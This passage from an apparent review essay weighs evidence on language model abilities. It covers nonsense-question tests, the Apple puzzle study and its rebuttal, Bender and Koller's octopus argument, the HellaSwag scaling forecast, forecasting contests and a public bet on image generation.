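The likelihood ratio is how much more often such evidence appears in nonsense questions than in sensible ones. Being 80% confident that a question is nonsense means giving odds of 4 to 1. If only one question in 10,000 is nonsense, the odds before seeing the evidence are 1 to 9,999, so reaching 4 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of about 40,000. If the prompt includes a warning that some questions will be nonsense, the expected share might be one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, and a ratio of 8 is enough. A simple heuristic could provide a ratio of 8. For instance, "Obama" and "prime number" rarely appear in the same sensible sentence, and noticing this doesn't require understanding what a prime number is.

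The two starting figures are invented, but the objection is a good one, and it explains Davis's results well. A model that relied on unusual combinations of words would pass rictic's test but fail on Dutch landscapes and hot dog stands. The objection does much less to defend Hofstadter's conclusion, because failing to overcome odds of nearly 10,000 to 1 doesn't show that GPT-3 had no concepts. People make the same kind of mistake, and nobody infers that they lack the concepts involved. In the Moses illusion, which Grzankowski and colleagues mention, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

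The objection also implies that a fairer test would ask the nonsense questions without any warning. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, users reported that, without the special prompt, it correctly handled Hofstadter and Bender's examples, which GPT-3 had failed. By then the questions were public, and OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, which may have made it more likely to challenge a question.

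Hofstadter had allowed in his essay that networks combining language with vision, hearing and action might come to recognise absurd questions. He put machine consciousness at least decades away, and asked readers not to hold him to it. In a podcast interview published in June 2023, he said ChatGPT and GPT-4 made him feel there might be something there that deserved the word "I". He thought such systems might soon be far more intelligent than people, perhaps in five years or in twenty. He found this terrifying and said his most basic beliefs were collapsing. In particular, he had never expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction.

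This was a remarkable change in a year, but it is weak evidence of what the nonsense questions showed about GPT-3. In the interview, Hofstadter was reacting to newer models and to decades of surprises in chess, Go and translation, and he didn't say that he had misjudged GPT-3.

### Giving models the practice that people get

Another problem with comparing models and people is that researchers often excuse human mistakes. They attribute a person's errors on a long sentence to limited memory, but treat the same errors by a model as evidence that it doesn't know the grammar. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) connects this habit with what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the tendency to judge other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Researchers can avoid it by testing people and models under matching conditions and either excusing both groups'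 mistakes or counting both.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which people and models were tested under different conditions. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models could make a verb agree with its subject when other clauses came between them, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". People did better than the models on the hard sentences. But the people had received detailed instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the test sentences with no introduction.

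Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with prompts that contained a few worked examples, roughly matching the practice people had been given. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people. The examples may have taught the models the task instead of revealing what they already knew, but the people's training may have done the same, so the comparison would still be even. Lampinen's result removes the evidence that people were better at this, but it doesn't show that models process such sentences the way people do.

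In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) asked whether extra task demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. The idea came from research on children, who may fail a task because they don't understand the question or can't hold all of it in mind. Hu and Frank tested four abilities in 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability.

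| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Did the gap shrink significantly as models grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Choose among given answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the tempting and the correct answer | No |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
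| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Answer a question about which sentence is better | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

In the grammar test, for example, the demanding method was to show a model "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" and ask it to pick the grammatical one by replying 1 or 2. The other method was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, so it had no question to interpret. Models generally did better with the second method, and the difference was largest for small models. A small model can apparently learn a rule of grammar without being able to answer a question about it.

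Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training, on the digit patterns and on word prediction. The model showed both abilities earlier in training when tested with the less demanding methods. A researcher who used only the demanding methods would have concluded that both abilities appeared later than they did.

The two comparisons between writing and choosing an answer need some caution. A model that knows nothing will still get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, but it will get almost no open questions right. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds:

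gap = log [ p / (1 − p) ] with choices − log [ q / (1 − q) ] without choices

Here p and q are the shares of correct answers. As q approaches zero, the gap grows without limit, and for one of the smallest models it was infinite. A large gap may therefore mean that the model has a hidden ability, or that it has no ability and can guess. The other two comparisons avoid this problem, because guessing scores 50% with either method in the grammar test, and word prediction doesn't involve choosing. But the grammar result is only just significant, and in two families of models the gap hardly changed with size.

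On balance, the study supports the suspicion that small models sometimes failed because they could not cope with the test, rather than because they lacked the ability it was meant to measure. This matters for the underclaiming argument because academics could often run or inspect only small models. But if the gap shrinks as models grow, the wording of the question is less likely to explain a failure by one of the largest.

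### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025 the leading models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. In June, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested several of them in *The Illusion of Thinking*, using four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

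Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times per model at each size, and allowed the main models up to 64,000 tokens (the chunks in which a model reads and writes text). On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's score fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. In the Hanoi and checkers puzzles, scores didn't improve even when the prompt contained a complete solution algorithm. They suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

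Lawsen (2025) replied within days with three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Anthropic's model Claude Opus largely wrote.

The most damaging criticism was that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat for three, yet the Apple team had marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases in a revised version and pointed out that models mostly failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. This is a fair answer, and the failure is striking because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web.

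Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of space. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. That was a sound reason to discard the largest Hanoi puzzles, and the Apple team removed everything above 12, but the limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks. An early version of Lawsen's reply had put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected the figure after commenters pointed out that they don't. The corrected reply argues that models cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but the Apple team found that the first wrong move usually came early, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

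The models may have failed because of occasional slips. One wrong move spoils the whole solution, so a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse as solutions get longer. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which is what one would expect if it had a 99.3% chance of getting each of the 255 moves right. At the same rate, it would solve five disks about 81% of the time and ten disks about 0.1% of the time.

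Two of the Apple team's results count against this explanation. If slips came at a constant rate, the number of disks wouldn't affect how soon the first one appeared. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. And when the researchers turned off the randomness in DeepSeek-R1's output, the model did slightly worse. The models seem to have lost track of the procedure, at least sometimes.

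Lawsen's remaining objection was that the test measured typing instead of reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded when asked for a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, though there were too few trials for exact figures. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who hands an integral to a computer hasn't shown any understanding of calculus. They are right that writing a famous program proves little about reasoning. But carrying out a thousand moves by hand without a mistake is also a strange measure of it, since most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would slip somewhere.

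The Apple paper still supports a narrower claim than its title. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures in text, even when given the instructions, and they also failed some short puzzles. The newer models in Lawsen's test, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, did well when asked to write a program, but the test did not show how well they would have done listing each move. None of these results are evidence about models released since.

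### When repeated failure is good evidence

Grzankowski and colleagues set out the reasoning behind most claims that a model lacks an ability. If the model had the ability, it would succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. It fails at one of them, so we should be less confident that it has the ability. They accept this reasoning only when a missing ability is the best explanation for the failure. A critic therefore has to rule out other explanations, and two older cases show that this is possible.

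Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar that would have let him combine them freely. Firestone takes this as much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

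In his other example, Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they scored at or near chance when they had to decide whether two shapes were the same. People need about six examples to learn one of these same-or-different problems, and the best network was still near chance on it after a million.

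That failure is convincing because the networks succeeded on similar pictures with the same kind of two-way answer, so the format and difficulty processing the images can't explain it. The networks also trained on a million examples, which rules out an unclear task as the cause. Even so, Firestone limits the conclusion to networks of that design and grants that another test could conceivably prove it wrong.

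Critics of language models can meet similar standards. They should first check that the task is possible as set, which would have caught the River Crossing error. They should also confirm that the model can do a matched task that needs the same format, length and vocabulary but not the ability in question. They should try several quite different prompts, with worked examples and room to reason, and fine-tune the model if they have access to it. If it still does no better than chance on a large number of new questions, they have good evidence that it lacks the ability. A score of 60% where people get 95% shows that the model is unreliable, which may be all a user needs to know, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing.

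The claim should also state its conditions. Another researcher can check the claim that a model "can't solve ten-disk puzzles in text without running code," and a later success with code won't refute it.

Once a critic has done this much, anyone who still believes the right prompt exists should have to produce it and test it on questions that weren't used to choose it. In 2022 rictic found a prompt that worked on Hofstadter's questions, but how reliable it was became clear only when it was tested on Davis's new ones.

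## The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning

A proof that language models can't learn meaning would make it unnecessary to test them with prompts. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) offered an argument of this kind. The paper grew out of a long Twitter dispute about whether models such as BERT understand language. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that Koller had suggested writing a peer-reviewed version to end the arguments, but that it "did not put an end to it".

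### Form, meaning and the octopus

The argument has four steps:

1. Form is whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands.
2. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language.
3. A language model, by definition, trains only on predicting text, so it gets form and nothing else.
4. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover the relation, so a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

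More exactly, if E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents (what people want to get across), then meaning is a set of pairs (e, i):

M ⊆ E × I

For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a real window in mind. Bender and Koller also define conventional meaning, the part that stays the same in every context, and argue that form can't teach this either, because people must be able to check that meaning against some world.

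The argument depends mostly on step 4, which they support with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only fall back on what B said to similar-looking messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what she means. They write that it would fail the test at this point if A survived long enough to notice.

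The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, because it has never had any contact with one, but it might still have something useful to say about the catapult. Someone could learn from text that coconuts are heavy and that thin rope snaps under load, and then suggest thicker rope without being able to recognise rope. Whether a system can learn enough of these connections from text is an empirical question. The amount of text matters too, since the octopus overheard two people chatting, while GPT-3 was trained on much of the web. Bender and Koller reply that quantity is irrelevant, which is right for recognising coconuts, but they haven't shown that it is irrelevant to giving advice.

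"Climbing towards NLU" also argues that because people constantly have new things to say, an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that didn't know what words refer to could instead pick up general rules, as people do when they learn to manipulate symbols in algebra.

"Climbing towards NLU" cites two studies which suggest that children need interaction to learn a language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from television. Television shows pictures along with the speech, so these children had more than language alone to learn from. The studies are weak evidence about what a system could learn from text with far more words than any child will ever hear.

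### Predictions in the paper

Bowman thought the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning was sound under some but not all mainstream definitions of meaning. If meaning connects language to something outside it, a system trained only on language can't learn it. But under that definition, a translation program doesn't grasp meaning even if it has built a rich model of the world from text and uses it for every sentence. The claim therefore implies nothing about how well a system can do tasks that take place entirely in text.

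That is the best reading of the thesis, but it is too generous, because Bender and Koller did make predictions about such tasks. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They also imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub and asking it to run a program. They treated the task as impossible, although a program and its output can both be text.

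Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They didn't explain why a model couldn't learn to do this from the text, given that interpreting the tests correctly would improve its predictions. The concession also applies well beyond Java, because ordinary text contains many similar records, such as worked sums and forum posts that quote a program's output.

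The most specific prediction in Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) is in an appendix. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations without selecting among them. Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five) and one gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. They had tested only one version of GPT-2, which had 774 million parameters, about half as many as the largest version.

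Another appendix tested GPT-2 on the bear example. In the prompt, a man called Robinson asks a survivalist what to do with his sticks. GPT-2 had the survivalist recommend punching the bear and running to the store, or strapping the sticks to his chest. When Crocodile Dundee replaced the survivalist, the advice was "Just hug it and die." Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 failed because it didn't know what the prompt meant.

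### GPT-3's answers

The arithmetic prediction was already wrong when the paper was presented in July 2020. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was a pure language model by the paper's definition. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers reliably. There are only about 10,000 such sums, so it could have memorised them. But it also did well on three-digit sums, of which there are about a million, and hardly any of the ones OpenAI tested were in the training data.

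Worked examples are only more text. Bender and Koller could reply that such examples supply something beyond form, as they say might be true of cues like "tl;dr", which people use to make a model summarise. But if text that shows what a symbol does counts as more than form, then GPT-3 never trained on form alone, because the web contains plenty of such text.

The bear example is harder to score. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, reported in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) that Gwern had run several of the paper's prompts on GPT-3. The model got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael thought this missed the point, because the bear stands for any new emergency that calls for creative thinking, and a model can recall standard advice about bears without thinking creatively. He added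 that a partner who needs such careful prompting isn't much help to A.

This is a fair defence of the bear example, but it doesn't apply to the claim about arithmetic, which was a prediction about a particular task. It also weakens the appendix as evidence, because if the scenario was only an illustration, neither GPT-3's good advice nor GPT-2's bad advice shows whether the model understands.

Michael's strong objection to the appendices was that they tested GPT-2 on a task it wasn't trained for. The octopus practises replying as B would and is tested on the same thing, but GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins with Robinson and a bear may well be a joke. He gave the example of BERT, whose top guesses for the blank in "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". Predicting words is a different task from saying something true, and people write about black sheep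 partly because most sheep aren't black. He argued that even an atom-for-atom copy of a person would fail a test of truthfulness if its job was to predict text.

Chris Potts told Quanta Magazine that he repeatedly tried to prove GPT-3 was a party trick by giving it logic questions, and then had to report to his group that it was "definitely much more" than that.

### From a thesis about meaning to a claim about ability

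Bowman quotes two of the papers that he thought had misused the thesis in this way.

Utama and colleagues (2020) cited Bender and Koller's paper for the claim that researchers had found fine-tuned models to be "simply better in leveraging biased patterns", with no better grasp of language. Bowman says this presents an argument about principle as a test result. His complaint is a little harsh, because the paper's review of earlier work contains a very similar sentence about Niven and Kao's study and McCoy and colleagues' HANS. Utama and colleagues seem to have been citing that review, not the paper's thesis. They still implied that the evidence covered many tasks, when Bender and Koller had cited studies of only two. The thesis also doesn't apply to fine-tuned models, as Bender and Koller say themselves, because the labels used in fine-tuning carry information beyond form.

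Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) accurately stated Bender and Koller's thesis that nobody can learn meaning from the form of sentences alone, but then used it to motivate a new regularisation technique, which constrains a model's training. The model still learned only from text, so the technique can't help if the thesis is true. A reader would naturally assume that Bender and Koller had found a fault in current models that better training could fix.

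The idea spread furthest through the title phrase of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. The part about meaning follows from the earlier thesis, but "haphazardly" doesn't, because it describes how a model chooses its words. A model with no access to the outside world might still choose them by an orderly and sophisticated process.

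Journalists often retold both ideas as claims about what models can do. In the New York magazine profile *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil writes that the octopus paper was meant to illustrate what language models "can and cannot do". WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities* paraphrases Bender as saying that these systems don't reason or create. Neither claim follows from a definition of meaning. A forum post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, concludes that the critique is refuted on some interpretations and valid on others, and that it persists because nobody defined it clearly. This seems right. The word "parrot" still describes a model trained only on text if it means a system with no contact with what its words refer to, but GPT-3's arithmetic was good evidence against the idea that such a model can only repeat what it has read.

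### What Bender and Koller said later

In a discussion during the conference, which Michael quotes, Bender wrote that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A". She wanted to show what is missing from the octopus's input, and so from a language model's. Koller still predicted that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that learned from form alone. If the octopus fooled A forever, Koller's claim would be false, but Bender's could still be true.

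Bender's later example of the National Library of Thailand fits her own version better. As *trip to library* (2025) quotes it, she asks readers who know no Thai to imagine having every book in the library except those with pictures or text in another language. Nobody in the example has to be fooled, so it focuses on what the reader lacks.

However, Bender kept using the old evidence. In slides for a medical audience in November 2023, she showed GPT-2's reply to the bear and concluded that the octopus had failed because it hadn't learned meaning. By then, GPT-3 was more than three years old and ChatGPT was almost one. GPT-2's reply is irrelevant if the point is only about input, and it was badly out of date if meant as evidence of what language models do. Bender (2024) told linguists that the distribution of words in text gives a clue to which words are similar in meaning, but "nothing like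 understanding".

### Other accounts of meaning

Some critics reject step 2. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, draws on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that the meaning of most words comes from their connections with other words. On this account, a model can use "justice" correctly if it has mastered the word's relations to words such as "fairness", "law" and "crime". Borchmann credits Piantadosi and Hill (2022) with examples such as "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco", which are meaningful even though nothing in the world fits either phrase.

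The examples show that a phrase can have meaning without a referent of its own, but not that a whole language could. People understand "king of San Francisco" because they know what a king is and which city San Francisco is. Bender and Koller also allow intents about purely imaginary worlds. Mańczak's account is partly compatible with their argument, because he thought a few basic words can't be defined by others and must be taken as self-evident. A critic of Bender and Koller who accepts that has to explain how a model learns what those words mean from text. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, goes further and denies that any word gets its meaning from the world.

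The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan cares less about definitions. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), he argues that the purpose of language is to do things with it, and that models that do those things well have learned language. He is answering critics such as Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote in their 2025 book that models only manipulate form, "with neither understanding nor communicative intent".

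That denial of intent can be challenged even on Bender and Koller's own definition. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, consider cases in which a model makes up a new name and uses it to refer to something. A library can only pass on the references its authors made, so Lederman and Mahowald take these cases as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. The inference is disputable, but it directly answers step 2 by giving a reason to think there is an intent behind the words.

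### Training on more than text

Bender and Koller limited their thesis to systems trained only on text. They said a system could conceivably learn some meaning if its training also included photos, labels or records of whether a conversation had succeeded. Developers have since added most of these. Leading models also train on images and on people's ratings of their answers, which are much like records of success.

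The additions matter for conversation. Lupyan observes that base models, which have only learned to predict text, know a great deal but make "lousy conversationalists", and that the public ignored GPT-3 until OpenAI released a fine-tuned version as ChatGPT. He also cites a 2025 study in which language models passed the Turing test, meaning that people couldn't reliably tell them from humans in text conversations. Because chatbots have learned from more than form, such results don't refute the thesis, but the thesis also can't show that ChatGPT doesn't understand. Bender needs a separate argument for that, such as evidence that ratings and pictures teach too little, and the 2020 paper doesn't provide one.

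### Whether any behaviour could refute it

Koller's prediction that a form-only system will fail some test is very hard to check, because passing any number of tests doesn't refute it. Michael, who otherwise defends much of the paper, points out this weakness. He also recalls a 2015 panel on a commonsense test that its designers had thought no simple statistical method could pass. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the designers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the test would not have been the one they thought it was. She was partly right, since other researchers later found shortcuts in the test, but someone who always gives this answer is no longer treating tests as evidence.

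Bender and Koller come close to naming a result that would count against their claim. Some systems learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller say that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that accurate translation may not require understanding after all. By that reasoning, any task could be said not to require understanding once a language model masters it. Marcus's claim that language models lack a model of the world has a similar problem when nobody says what success would count against it.

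One of Bender and Koller's thought experiments would be a real test of step 4, though. They imagine a system trained on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing to connect the two. It is then asked how many dogs in a new photo are jumping. They consider this impossible because the system has no evidence of which words go with which things. But the translation systems they mention have a similar problem, and those systems find matching patterns in two languages without paired sentences. If a system could match patterns in text to patterns in photos the same way, it would have learned what "dog" refers to without being shown, and step 4 would be false by Bender and Koller's own definition of meaning.

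## Forecasts of what scaling would not achieve

Bender and Koller's most specific prediction, that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", was already wrong by the time they presented it. Most claims about the limits of language models can't be refuted as clearly, because they specify neither a number nor a date. But some researchers and bloggers made forecasts that can be scored.

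### HellaSwag and the 100,000 GPU-years

BERT had mastered SWAG, a test of predicting what happens next, within months. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a harder successor. They used BERT to filter the wrong endings and took many of the passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

They then asked how much computing it would take to close that gap if nothing else changed. For each existing model, they estimated how many hours of pretraining it would have needed on one good graphics card of the day. They plotted accuracy against the logarithm of those hours and fitted a straight line:

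accuracy = a + b × log10(hours)

Here b is the number of points a model gains each time the hours increase tenfold. Setting accuracy to the human score and solving for hours gives:

hours = 10^((95.6 − a) / b)

The estimate was about 10^9 hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single GPU. Such an estimate changes greatly with small changes in the assumed rate of improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 10,000 hours of pretraining scores 47% and that each tenfold increase in pretraining adds ten points. Reaching the human score then takes about five tenfold increases, or 10^9 hours. If each increase adds twelve points instead, four are enough, and the estimate drops to 10^8. A handful of models that differed in design as well as in training time can't determine the rate that precisely.

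Models outperformed the projected trend almost immediately. In July 2019, two months after the paper appeared, the benchmark's public leaderboard listed RoBERTa at 85.2%. At ten points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain over BERT would have required several thousand times BERT's compute, and RoBERTa used far less. In March 2023, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, a fraction of a point below the human score.

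Zellers and colleagues had made the forecast on the condition that neither algorithms nor computing would improve. Both improved, so strictly speaking they weren't wrong. The total of "100,000 years" also sounded further beyond what a company would be willing to buy than it was. A card of the type they chose, doing ordinary arithmetic at full speed for 10^9 hours, would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, spread over thousands of much faster chips.

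Zellers and colleagues also warned that future models might reach the human score by picking up on spurious patterns. An audit of the dataset in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) makes that worry look reasonable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It flagged implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them and grammar or typing errors in the wrong endings of 68.6%. One wrong ending recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". In 8% of the questions, more than one ending was acceptable.

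When Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening passage and left only the endings, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. They concluded that the passage plays no decisive role in those cases. This repeats the mistake that Srikanth and Rudinger had criticized, since a model may use the passage when it has one and still choose the answer it would have guessed without it. The audit's own results show that the passage matters. OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored about 87% with the passage and 65% without it. When the model had to pick from all four endings shown together, it scored 86% and 50%.

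The audit's conclusion that HellaSwag is a "weak proxy" for common sense but still carries some useful signal is about right. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that recommends a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag, goes too far when it takes the unchanged answers to suggest shallow pattern matching. The forecast was about a score, so the audit doesn't make it correct. But the audit does mean that GPT-4's 95.3% is poor evidence of human-level common sense, and that BERT's 47.3% was not a reliable measure of how much common sense BERT lacked.

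### Forecasters with money at stake

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest in which 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

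| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and someone had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was far too hard for models. The forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found startlingly high, but models reached that level in less than a year. The results on both language benchmarks fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

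The MATH result depended on chance timing, because Google published Minerva, the winning model, on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But they also underestimated MMLU, and models kept improving, to 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU by June 2023. Low pay does not explain the error either. The average prize was only about $20 per question, but Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to a forecasting group with a strong track record, and its forecast for 2026 gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score higher than Minerva's in 2022.

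Progress fell short of the forecast only on the altered-image benchmark. This single result does not concern language, but it fits the critics' complaint that systems become capable faster than they become robust.

A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar outcome. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and some "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what then happened:

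| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four questions are related, so the errors on them count as fewer than four separate mistakes. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't underestimating technology in general. Few of them probably had a stake in disputes within NLP. Bowman blamed underclaiming on the fight against hype, but these forecasters also expected too little of language models, though they had no hype to fight and could win prizes for accuracy.

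### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

At about the same time, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked NLP researchers for their own opinions and their guesses about what their peers believed. Bowman was one of the survey's organisers. The analysis covered 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

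Only 17% of the survey's respondents agreed that larger versions of existing techniques, with the data and computing that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and a similar share thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts.

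A researcher who criticised faith in scaling in 2022 may have felt like a dissenter but was in the majority. The sample leaned towards Americans, academics and people who had heard about the survey on Twitter, so 17% is a rough figure, but the 30-point gap is too wide to dismiss on those grounds. It would be unfair to count the other 83% as failed forecasters, because the statement was extreme and someone could reject it while expecting every result in the tables above. Most respondents (57%) agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as broadly able as a person.

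### Bets between critics and enthusiasts

Public bets should settle such arguments if the two sides can agree on terms. In 2022 Marcus offered a bet that GPT-4 would still make the kinds of mistakes he had been collecting. Alexander declined because he would have won only if GPT-4 were perfect. He published his own forecasts up to 2030 instead, with a confidence level for each.

Alexander did make a bet that June with a commenter called Vitor, about programs that draw pictures from written descriptions. These programs tended to include everything in a description but combine it wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of a fox. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of this. Vitor thought the fault reflected a fundamental limitation of such systems, and that fixing it might take general intelligence. They staked $100 on five prompts, Alexander explains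 in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. One asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a woman has a raven perched on her shoulder and the bird holds a key in its beak. On 1 June 2025 the best available program would draw each prompt ten times. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

| Date | Program | Prompts drawn correctly | Who graded |
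|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3, corrected to 1 | Alexander, then a professional data-labelling team |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | The same team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern as the agreed judge |

A few months into the bet, in September 2022, Alexander wrongly announced victory, and he withdrew the claim after the labelling team disagreed. The terms were generous to him, because they allowed ten attempts at every prompt. A program with only a one in ten chance of success on each attempt would have had about a 77% chance of winning. GPT-4o produced all five scenes at the first attempt, so Vitor's three-year forecast was wrong.

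In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but not that AI had mastered composition, the skill of building a whole from specified parts. He argued that success on well-known prompts shows little, because developers can train a model on them. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. But he also reported that it correctly drew a scene he had made up, with a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which memorising Alexander's prompts wouldn't have helped it do.

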